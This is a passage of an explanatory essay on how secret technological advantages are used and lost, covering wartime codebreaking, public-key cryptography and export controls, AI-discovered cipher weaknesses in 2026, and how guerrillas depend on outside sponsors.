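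The extra 64 ships are a rough estimate. Dönitz chose which convoys to pursue, and when he had several decrypts to work from, he may have neglected convoys that his boats would otherwise have found. The estimate also leaves out the help the Allies got from breaking Enigma. Still, German codebreaking seems to have accounted for a large share of the sinkings, about a quarter, before the Allies shut off this source.

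The Allies took months to establish that the Germans were reading their messages. On the night of 18 February 1943 Dönitz rearranged three groups of U-boats within half an hour, and a successful attack on a convoy followed. American codebreakers suspected that he had read an Allied message, but U-boats often waited in the wrong place, which suggested that he was not reading Allied messages. In some of those cases the Allies had probably rerouted the convoy because they were reading Enigma, which made the German codebreaking harder to detect. The Americans also had no access to the files of convoy orders, and British and American communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how often each order had been sent, or in which cipher.

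In the middle of May the Allies decrypted three German messages containing information that they could match to particular Allied dispatches. On 10 June they replaced the cipher used for those dispatches. The U-boats had already withdrawn from the North Atlantic, so the change helped keep them from recovering but can't explain their defeat in May.

German orders were supposed to prevent this kind of discovery. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* describes a secret bulletin, of which the German navy distributed only 22 copies. The bulletin printed decrypted information in heavy black boxes and warned that if the enemy learned of the source, he could destroy months or years of work by changing his ciphers. Officers could radio such information to ships only in exceptional cases, and then had to reword it and leave out the source. The Americans thought they might never have proved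 that the cipher was broken if the Germans had followed these rules more carefully.

### The cost of using a secret

A secret advantage has little value if the leader never uses it, but each use gives the rival another chance to notice. Suppose that every use is worth *v* and carries a risk *r* that the rival will find out and put an end to the advantage. If the leader has *n* occasions to use it, the total it can expect is

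*v*(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)/*r*.

A careless leader might gain 1 on each occasion at a one-in-ten risk, while a careful leader might gain half as much, because it lets some opportunities go, at a one-in-a-hundred risk. Over 100 occasions, the careful leader can expect to gain about 32 and the careless one 10. Over 10 occasions, the careless leader can expect to gain more, with 6.5 against 4.8. In this example, caution is the better choice if the leader expects at least 19 occasions.

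This helps explain why Britain protected Enigma so strictly in a war that might last for years. It also suggests that a leader should become less careful as the end of a war approaches, or before a single battle that will settle it. Window is the extreme case, because using it was certain to reveal the secret: German gunners could pick up the strips from the ground. No precaution could have lowered that risk, so the British could only choose the most useful time to start using it.

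Real risks are less regular than in the formula. Dönitz grew suspicious in 1941 and added a rotor, yet Germany went on using Enigma until the end of the war. Rivals tend to trust a system they have paid for, and changing every machine in a navy is expensive. In March 1943 the Germans unknowingly did Bletchley serious harm by issuing a new weather code book. According to Sale, the codebreakers then had to regain access through the short signals that U-boats sent when they sighted a target. A rival may therefore cancel a hidden advantage through a routine change, without suspecting that the advantage exists.

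### The Soviet cipher changes of 1948

After the war, American codebreakers turned to the Soviet Union's ciphers. By 1948 they were reading messages from its armed forces, police and industry, and had what *The Korean War* (2005) calls a remarkably complete picture of Soviet national security. Within months they could no longer read any of these ciphers.

The best-documented date is 25 August 1948. According to the official history of American codebreaking released by the US Department of Defense, the Americans intercepted an order that day from the chief of the Soviet general staff to send enciphered messages only by landline, where foreign radio operators could not hear them. Radio links then went silent one by one and returned with new ciphers and procedures. The codebreakers called the loss "Black Friday", although 25 August was a Wednesday. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* instead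 describes a single coordinated change on Friday 29 October. *The Korean War* supports the account of a gradual change and says that none of the losses came at the end of a week.

The Americans had done little with their secret that the Soviet Union could have noticed. The leak most likely came from William Weisband, a linguist in the US Army's codebreaking agency whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in 1934. The US Department of Defense's *Days of Bourbon* concludes that he probably alerted the Soviets. The official history is less certain, and also mentions the British spies Kim Philby, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, as well as captured German codebreakers who may have told their Soviet interrogators which ciphers were weak. In the formula, *r* stays above zero as long as insiders know the secret, however carefully the leader uses it.

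The United States kept one part of its advantage. In a project called Venona, the codebreaker Meredith Gardner and colleagues were working on Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s, which the Americans had recorded long before they could read them. A 1944 message contained a report by Klaus Fuchs on the American bomb project. Fuchs confessed, which led investigators to other spies. Prosecutors never presented the decrypted messages in court, and their use of confessions and other evidence kept the source secret from the public.

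The Soviet Union knew about Venona. Philby was the British liaison officer for the project, and early in 1951 he warned Maclean that investigators were closing in, so that Maclean could escape to Moscow. But the Soviet Union could not change the cipher on messages it had already sent. All the Venona messages that revealed Soviet spies in the United States dated from 1946 or earlier, and the Americans went on decrypting them until 1980.

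## Published cryptography against stronger intelligence agencies

In the early 1970s the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, knew far more about codes than any university or company. Outsiders have probably never caught up with them at breaking codes, but by the late 1990s anyone with a home computer could encrypt a message so well that, as far as is publicly known, neither agency could decrypt it.

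### How far ahead the agencies were

Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had always needed to share a key, a secret number or setting, beforehand. U-boats carried printed lists of Enigma settings. James Ellis of GCHQ, like everyone else, thought this was unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a wartime Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. It described a telephone line on which the listener adds noise to drown out the speaker, then subtracts it because he knows what he added. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the speaker has no secret. Ellis realised that people could do without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he showed that this could work in principle for written messages, using enormous tables of numbers.

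Ellis left the practical methods to colleagues who knew more number theory. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and reveals only their product, *N*, which anyone may know. The sender encrypts a message by raising it to the power *N* and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. Decrypting the message requires *P* and *Q*, and Cocks knew no fast way to find them from a large *N*.

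Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a method that passes a message back and forth three times. Williamson later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a key in the open. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23, and sends the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵, and sends 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, working back to the secret powers would take far too much computing.

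Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, knew nothing of this work when they published the same ideas in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, which differs only slightly from Cocks's method.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
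| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The three-month lead is misleading, because Williamson wrote up his key exchange long after he thought of it. GCHQ seems to have gained little from any of these inventions, and it did not announce them until 1997. It also underestimated Diffie and Hellman. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that the two had little idea how to make their scheme practical. They worked it out within a month. They also thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Ellis does not claim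 that GCHQ invented these.

The longest known lead was in differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Some patterns are more likely under certain keys, so they help reveal the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. They found that it easily defeated several ciphers but worked poorly against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the US government had made a standard in 1977. The method would have been quicker than trying every key if DES had scrambled each message in 15 rounds, but DES used 16.

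In 1994, Coppersmith revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis when it designed DES and had built in safeguards. As a result, an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen messages. After talks with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasoning secret to preserve an American advantage over other countries. Meanwhile, outsiders designed ciphers without knowing they had to resist this attack. Biham and Shamir could break the original version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, with as few as eight chosen messages.

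The table can include only secrets that somebody later disclosed and outsiders matched. If the agencies discovered something in the 1970s that nobody else has found since, that lead is now about fifty years long and is missing from the table.

### Why a weaker follower could protect itself

A follower can keep the agencies out without being as good at breaking codes, because it only has to make decryption require too much computation. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all but hardly slows the user's computer.

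The Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 56-bit key. According to *The Legacy of DES*, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the cipher when IBM submitted it, and the NSA cut the key to less than half its original length. Diffie and Hellman objected in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys.

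That machine needed about nine days to try every 56-bit key, and at the same speed it would need about 120 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. A billion machines, each a thousand times faster, would still need 120 million years. This protection requires little computation from users. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001, uses ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key, so doubling the key length adds only about 40 per cent more computation.

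Public-key methods have a similar advantage. Cocks estimated that an interceptor's work would grow roughly as *N*^(1/4), while a user's would grow as the square or cube of the number of digits in *N*. Lengthening *N* from 100 digits to 200 multiplies the user's work by four to eight, but raises the interceptor's from about 10²⁵ steps to 10⁵⁰.

One can therefore convert an agency's lead into bits of key length. If its computers and methods together make it *s* times as fast as the user assumed, the user needs log₂ *s* more bits to be as safe as before. A millionfold lead requires 20 more bits and a trillionfold lead requires 40, which is why a large gap in capability could matter so little.

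Published cryptography is in danger if someone finds a mathematical shortcut that far exceeds its safety margin. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 volunteers factored it in eight months, using a better method and about 1,600 computers. RSA survived because users could move to longer numbers, which they could do only because someone had published the better method. Many now use numbers of more than 600 digits.

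### The fight over who could use strong encryption

The agencies saw early that they would lose part of their advantage. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler, whom Bomgardner quotes, wrote that this advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread ideas that only the agency had known.

At first, officials put pressure on researchers. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export laws. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that autumn because Stanford's lawyers thought a prosecution would be harder to defend against if the students presented them. The next year the government ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret, but withdrew the order after protests.

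Export law was a more effective obstacle. The United States treated encryption software as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could easily export only versions with keys of about 40 bits. Netscape therefore sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and offered a 40-bit version abroad. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

The law was hard to enforce against free software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad and scan back into a computer.

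In 1993 the US government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, but few people bought it. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key that unlocked the calls, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to verify that users were transmitting the information investigators needed. A user could find a fake version of that information that passed the check after about 65,000 tries, and then use the strong cipher without giving the government access.

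Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before the hearing. From January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

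The courts were one reason for this retreat. Another was commercial pressure. Software companies complained they were losing sales, and a 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000 the American standards institute, NIST, chose a design by two Belgians to replace DES, after an open competition in which anyone could attack the entries. In 2003 the NSA approved that cipher, AES, to protect top-secret American information.

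The government could not recall ciphers that people worldwide had already copied. It could tolerate them more easily than a rival's bomb, because encryption gives a follower no way to attack anyone, though it does protect criminals and enemy armies. Followers didn't need to trust each other or pool their resources, since anyone could check a published cipher and show everyone else a flaw. A student could install PGP in an afternoon, while the Soviet Union had needed mines, reactors and four years to end the atomic monopoly.

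The controls did give the agencies more time, however. Most email and web traffic remained unencrypted for years after the rules changed, because encryption was inconvenient and few services turned it on by default. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites use weak keys left over from the export rules.

### Ways around strong encryption

According to a book from the National Academies Press, an adversary who can't break a cipher may break into the computers at either end or bribe someone who runs them. The agencies did both and also influenced the design of the encryption.

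From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. Germany sold its share in the 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation worked best against weaker states, which trusted a design they could not properly inspect.

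The NSA also had a chance to weaken a public standard. Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA design for a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, and could then use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it produced afterward.

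Nobody outside the NSA has proved that it kept such a number, but documents that Edward Snowden took from the agency in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and NIST dropped the generator the next year. In 2015 the network company Juniper, which used the generator in its firewalls, discovered that intruders had replaced the *Q* in its software with their own. Another spy agency had probably begun to exploit the weakness that the NSA may have used.

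Published designs therefore protect people only if experts examine them and companies act on what they find. Shumow and Ferguson warned about the generator six years before Snowden's disclosures, yet several companies kept using it.

Hacking gets around encryption by reading messages before the sender's device encrypts them or after the recipient's device decrypts them. It is risky for the leader because victims can copy the tools. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA, and within weeks someone used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals. Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, such as who contacted whom, when and from where.

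### "Going dark" and the "golden age of surveillance"

Around 2010 the FBI began warning that it was "going dark", meaning that there were more and more messages it had the legal right to read but could not. In 2011 Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad replied that investigators were living in a golden age for surveillance. Mobile phones recorded where people were, online services recorded whom they knew, and databases held far more about them than any police force could have collected before. Swire and Ahmad argued that police would be foolish to trade their powers of 2011 for those of 1990.

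The FBI compares what it can read with what a judge would let it read, while its critics compare what it can learn now with what it could learn in the past. Both gaps can grow at once. The FBI is right that metadata can't always replace content, for instance when prosecutors must prove what two people agreed to do.

The FBI exaggerated how often encryption locked it out of devices. It said that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Press reports put the real figure between 1,000 and 2,000. The argument that this is a golden age of surveillance seems stronger for the intelligence agencies, which have more hackers than the police and less need for evidence that will stand up in court. Encryption still hinders them, because hacking thousands of phones takes much more effort than copying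 unencrypted traffic from a cable. It has done more to limit how many people they can watch closely than to keep any particular person out of their reach.

### The British order to Apple

Governments can also order companies to keep access to their customers' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's online storage on the user's devices, so Apple can't hand over the contents. In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to give it access to such data from users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the feature from British users the next month.

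American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US government said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In September the Home Office issued a second order limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, this change ended Apple's first legal challenge in October, and the press reported a new challenge in August 2026. Privacy International is also suing the government over the same powers.

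For almost two years the British government refused to say whether it had served Apple with a secret encryption order. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal that hears surveillance cases confirmed that the order existed, reasoning that this would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't already learn elsewhere. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges have not decided whether the order is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the order only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and compares such access to a judge's warrant to search a home.

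The order changed the encryption available by default to millions of people without weakening any cipher. A determined user in Britain can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them, but most people will use whatever their phone offers. A government that can't withdraw a published algorithm may still be able to pressure the few companies that deliver it to most users.

### AI and the search for weaknesses

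In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in encryption faster than human experts had. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit programming mistakes in almost all the software its testers tried, including several widely used encryption libraries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the model had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of two ciphers.

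The more serious weakness was in HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as protection against future quantum computers. The model used a hidden symmetry to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The cryptographer Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack also cut the strength of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, so breaking it takes about a million times less computation but is still impractical. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and that its designers have since withdrawn it from NIST's process.

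The model also sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES, with seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. This removes eight to ten bits of work from an attack that already required far too much computation to be practical. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

AI agents have also found mistakes in how researchers assemble larger systems from sound parts. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) let agents propose and test attacks, then checked the results himself. Eight published designs failed to meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to lock a sender into a single message, but the sender could open this one to reveal any message. In every case the mistake was in the construction, and the underlying hard mathematical problem remained unsolved.

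At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it has no practical use unless someone improves it enormously. Three companion papers supported the security of that family of ciphers.

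A few days later, a more urgent AI discovery became public. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption already in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites New York Times sources who say the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, a public-key method that protects web browsing, messages and bank transactions. By that account, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November, so Anthropic's lead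 may have lasted only weeks.

The NSA may have been ahead of both. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the agency dropped 256-bit curves from its list of approved methods in 2015, and that the methods it kept are still acceptable as a stopgap. He suspects that it already knew of a computationally demanding attack on those curves. The timing is consistent with this, but the agency would have made the same choice if it had only wanted a wider safety margin.

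The secrecy gives defenders time, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weakness is. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But Wang says RSA is safe. Rivals also now know there is something to find, much as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

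Followers can still protect themselves because the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are already public. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses one of them, usually combined with an older method so that an attacker would have to break both. The rest of the transition is slower, and in June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early, and Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting some elliptic-curve certificates in March, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

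New encryption can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can decrypt it later, as American codebreakers did with the Soviet messages they read in the Venona project.

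## Guerrilla resistance and its dependence on outside sponsors

Encryption can protect people's messages from a stronger state, but it can't stop that state from invading. Once an army has invaded, the inhabitants can still try to inflict enough losses to make it leave. They have usually done this through guerrilla warfare, in which small groups attack where the enemy is weak and withdraw before it can use its full strength. But many successful guerrillas had an outside sponsor, a third state that gave them arms, money or refuge, so it is hard to tell how much they achieved on their own.

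### How often the weaker side has won

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examines 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. He measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He includes a war if the stronger side still has at least five times the weaker side's power. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. By this measure, the United States had about 50 times as much power, even after the halving.

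The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars, but its share of victories fell in every period.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The table covers 198 wars, of which the stronger side won 141. The overall figure, 71.5 per cent of 200 wars, equals 143 victories, so the two remaining wars, the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, must both count as victories for the stronger side. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book mentions Afghanistan as a war that the United States won in a few months. The Taliban, whom the Americans had driven from power, retook the country in 2021.

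Arreguín-Toft's article of the same title (2001) also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Most unfinished wars are recent, so this rule probably makes the decline look steeper than it was.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, found a similar decline in a separate count of 286 guerrilla wars fought against governments from 1800 to 2005. Great powers won 81 per cent of their wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterward, while the rate for other states fell from 80 to 33 per cent. These figures also treat draws as defeats. Lyall and Wilson think they have missed some nineteenth-century wars, especially those in which a government destroyed the whole society that rebelled. Adding those wars would raise the early win rate further.

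None of these figures directly measures how technological leaders fare against followers. Arreguín-Toft leaves technology out of his measure of power and treats it as a factor that multiplies or divides the power a state already has. A populous country with a large, badly armed force could therefore count as stronger than a small industrial one. In practice, many of the stronger sides were colonial powers or superpowers, which also had better weapons. Those weapons improved enormously between 1850 and 1999, yet the sides that had them won less often as the period went on.

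### Explanations for the decline

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that guerrillas and the foreign power occupying their country have unequal stakes. The guerrillas are fighting for survival, but they cannot invade the foreign power's homeland, so that power's survival is never in doubt. Its government has to justify the war's deaths and expense to people who have other priorities.

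Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain went to war with two small Boer republics in southern Africa in 1899 partly because it thought its hold on India depended on the sea route around the Cape. He also points out that if unequal power always produces unequal stakes, the strong should have lost as often in 1820 as in 1970.

His own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one aims to break its will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. He expects the stronger side to win when both sides use the same type of strategy, because nothing then offsets its advantage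 in power.

| | Weaker side defends in open battle | Weaker side uses guerrilla warfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks armed forces** | Stronger side should win | Weaker side should win |
| **Stronger side attacks civilians** | Weaker side should win | Stronger side should win |

The record fits this prediction fairly well. The stronger side won 77 per cent of the wars with matching strategies, and the weaker side won 64 per cent of those with opposite strategies. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7. But only 22 wars had opposite strategies, compared with 151 that had matching ones, according to a table that Adrien Schu reproduces in a review for the French Ministry of Defence. The weaker side therefore won 14 wars with opposite strategies and about 35 with matching ones, so most of its victories came where the theory predicts defeat.

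The theory also explains little of the long decline. Arreguín-Toft thinks that rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied the methods Mao Zedong had used to win in China, while the great powers trained for tank battles in Europe. As a result, the share of wars with opposite strategies rose from 5.9 per cent in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98. Moving a war from matching to opposite strategies lowers the stronger side's chance of winning by about 40 percentage points. If those odds had stayed constant, the change in strategies would have lowered its overall share of victories by

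(0.222 − 0.059) × 40 ≈ 7 percentage points.

The actual fall was 39 points. Schu shows that much of the rest came from stronger sides winning less often even when strategies matched. Their share of victories in those wars fell from 93 per cent in 1800–49 to 68 per cent after 1950.

Lyall and Wilson blame the strong armies' technology. Until the First World War, soldiers bought or seized much of their food and fodder from the people around them. This was often brutal, but it taught them the local language and who held power in each village, which helped them tell guerrillas from everyone else. Modern armies bring fuel, ammunition and spare parts from home, and use many soldiers to run and repair machines. They see less of the population and learn less from it, so they are more likely to punish the wrong people and drive them to the guerrillas.

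In Lyall and Wilson's data, governments with more mechanised armies lost more often, as did occupiers and governments whose enemies had outside help. They also compared how well two American divisions, one more mechanised than the other, gathered information in northern Iraq in 2003–04. Later research on American and British units in Iraq, described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, suggests that the effect of heavy equipment also depends on how commanders use it.

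The political scientist Paul MacDonald disputes that these wars themselves have changed. He argues that nineteenth-century colonial powers had more political will, more local collaborators and less interference from other states, and could choose which wars to fight. His explanation is hard to separate from Lyall and Wilson's, because armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that empires were losing support at home and abroad. The comparison within Iraq avoids that problem, but it covers only two divisions, too few to explain a trend over two centuries.

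### How guerrillas outlast a stronger army

To survive, guerrillas first have to avoid the battles their enemy is best equipped to win. Mack cites Mao's view that the Sudanese lost at Omdurman because they fought a modern army on its own terms. North Vietnamese commanders learned the same lesson in 1965 and 1966, when American troops and aircraft repeatedly destroyed their regular units in open fighting. They then shifted more effort to guerrilla warfare, and when their regulars did fight, those units tried to get too close to the Americans for aircraft and artillery to fire safely.

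Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and people to feed and inform them. An occupier usually needs the same people to grow food, pay taxes and staff the local government, so it can't simply treat them all as enemies. If it uses heavy weapons against fighters who live among them, it kills civilians and gives the survivors a reason to resist.

This protection depends on the occupier's restraint, because guerrillas leave their homes and families within its reach. In March 1900, after the British had captured the first Boer capital, the Boer commanders were almost evenly split over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British decency decided them on a guerrilla war. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and won the war in 1902. Russia had defeated the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus by 1859, after cutting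 down the Chechen forests where their fighters hid. An occupier that wants only the land, and is willing to kill or expel the people on it, has much less to fear from guerrillas.

When the occupier is more restrained, guerrillas can try to outlast its political will. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary of such wars: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." In 1954 the Vietnamese communists captured a French base at Dien Bien Phu. Only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina were there, but the French government could not persuade the country to send more, and gave up the war. In Algeria the French army had up to 400,000 men and broke the rebel organisation in the capital, partly by torture. The torture and the growing cost of the war helped turn French opinion against it, and France left within a few years.

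That is doubtful as a general rule. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Connable and Libicki's study of 89 insurgencies, found that the median one lasted ten years and that governments became slightly more likely to win as time passed. The two claims are compatible because Mack was writing about foreign powers that could go home, while many of the governments in RAND's study were fighting in their own country. Those governments had nowhere to withdraw to, so their stakes were as high as the rebels'.

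### What sponsors contribute

The same study recorded what outside help the insurgents had. The table divides those with state support according to whether it continued.

| Outside support | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, and it continued | 19 | 3 | 10 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Only from others, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 | 6 |
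| None | 1 | 12 | 9 |

Insurgents who kept a state sponsor won 19 of their 22 wars that had a clear outcome. Those who lost their sponsor won 2 of 10, and those with no outside support won 1 of 13. RAND elsewhere counts 3 wins out of 18 for this last group.

Insurgents also did better when they had a refuge, winning 23 of 52 wars, compared with three of 22 for those without one. But insurgents whose refuge was in a neighbouring state too weak to keep them out did no better than average. This suggests that a refuge helps most when it comes with a friendly government, which can also provide weapons and training. Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that rough terrain helps insurgents win.

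RAND warns that its findings are correlations and may not show causes. Sponsors may choose groups that already look capable. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, studied groups that had not yet begun large-scale fighting as well as those that had. After accounting for features that attract sponsors, such as members with combat experience, they found that knowing whether a group had a sponsor added little to predictions of whether it would fight a civil war. They did not test whether sponsored groups win, but sponsors' preference for capable groups could also affect RAND's figures. Sponsors may also abandon groups that are already losing, in which case defeat would partly explain the loss of support.

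In the Greek Civil War, the rebels lost their main refuge largely because of a quarrel between other governments. Communist Yugoslavia had armed and sheltered them, but it broke with Stalin in 1948 and closed its border in July 1949, after the Greek Communist Party sided with him. The rebels had lost by October. The Greek army was already improving with American help, so the closed border probably hastened a defeat that might have come anyway.

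Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001), in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, rate refuge, money, political backing and direct military help as the most useful kinds of outside support. One committed sponsor may help more than many inconsistent ones. In Angola, a dozen governments helped the rebel group UNITA at various times, but none backed it steadily. In 1975 its main rival, the MPLA, received Soviet tanks, rockets and aircraft as well as thousands of Cuban soldiers, and held the capital.

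Arreguín-Toft checked whether his results depended on sponsors. Among weaker sides without outside support, those whose strategy was opposite to the stronger side's were three times as likely to win as those whose strategy matched it, so strategy seems to matter by itself. But RAND's count suggests that few unsupported fighters win at all.

### Vietnam

In Vietnam, the best-known defeat of a technological leader by a poorer enemy, the winning side had two powerful sponsors. The historian Jeffrey Record, whom RAND quotes, calls the communist victory "a triumph of foreign help". Between 1964 and 1975 China sent North Vietnam about 1.9 million small arms, 64,500 artillery pieces and mortars, 560 tanks and 160 aircraft. More than 150,000 Chinese troops were serving there at the peak in 1967. The Soviet Union had supplied 90 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles and 340 aircraft by 1972.

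American leaders avoided invading North Vietnam partly because they feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. Instead, they bombed the North from 1965 to 1968, hoping to make its government stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North used Soviet missiles, radar and fighters to shoot down some of the bombers, and could replace much of what it lost with imports.

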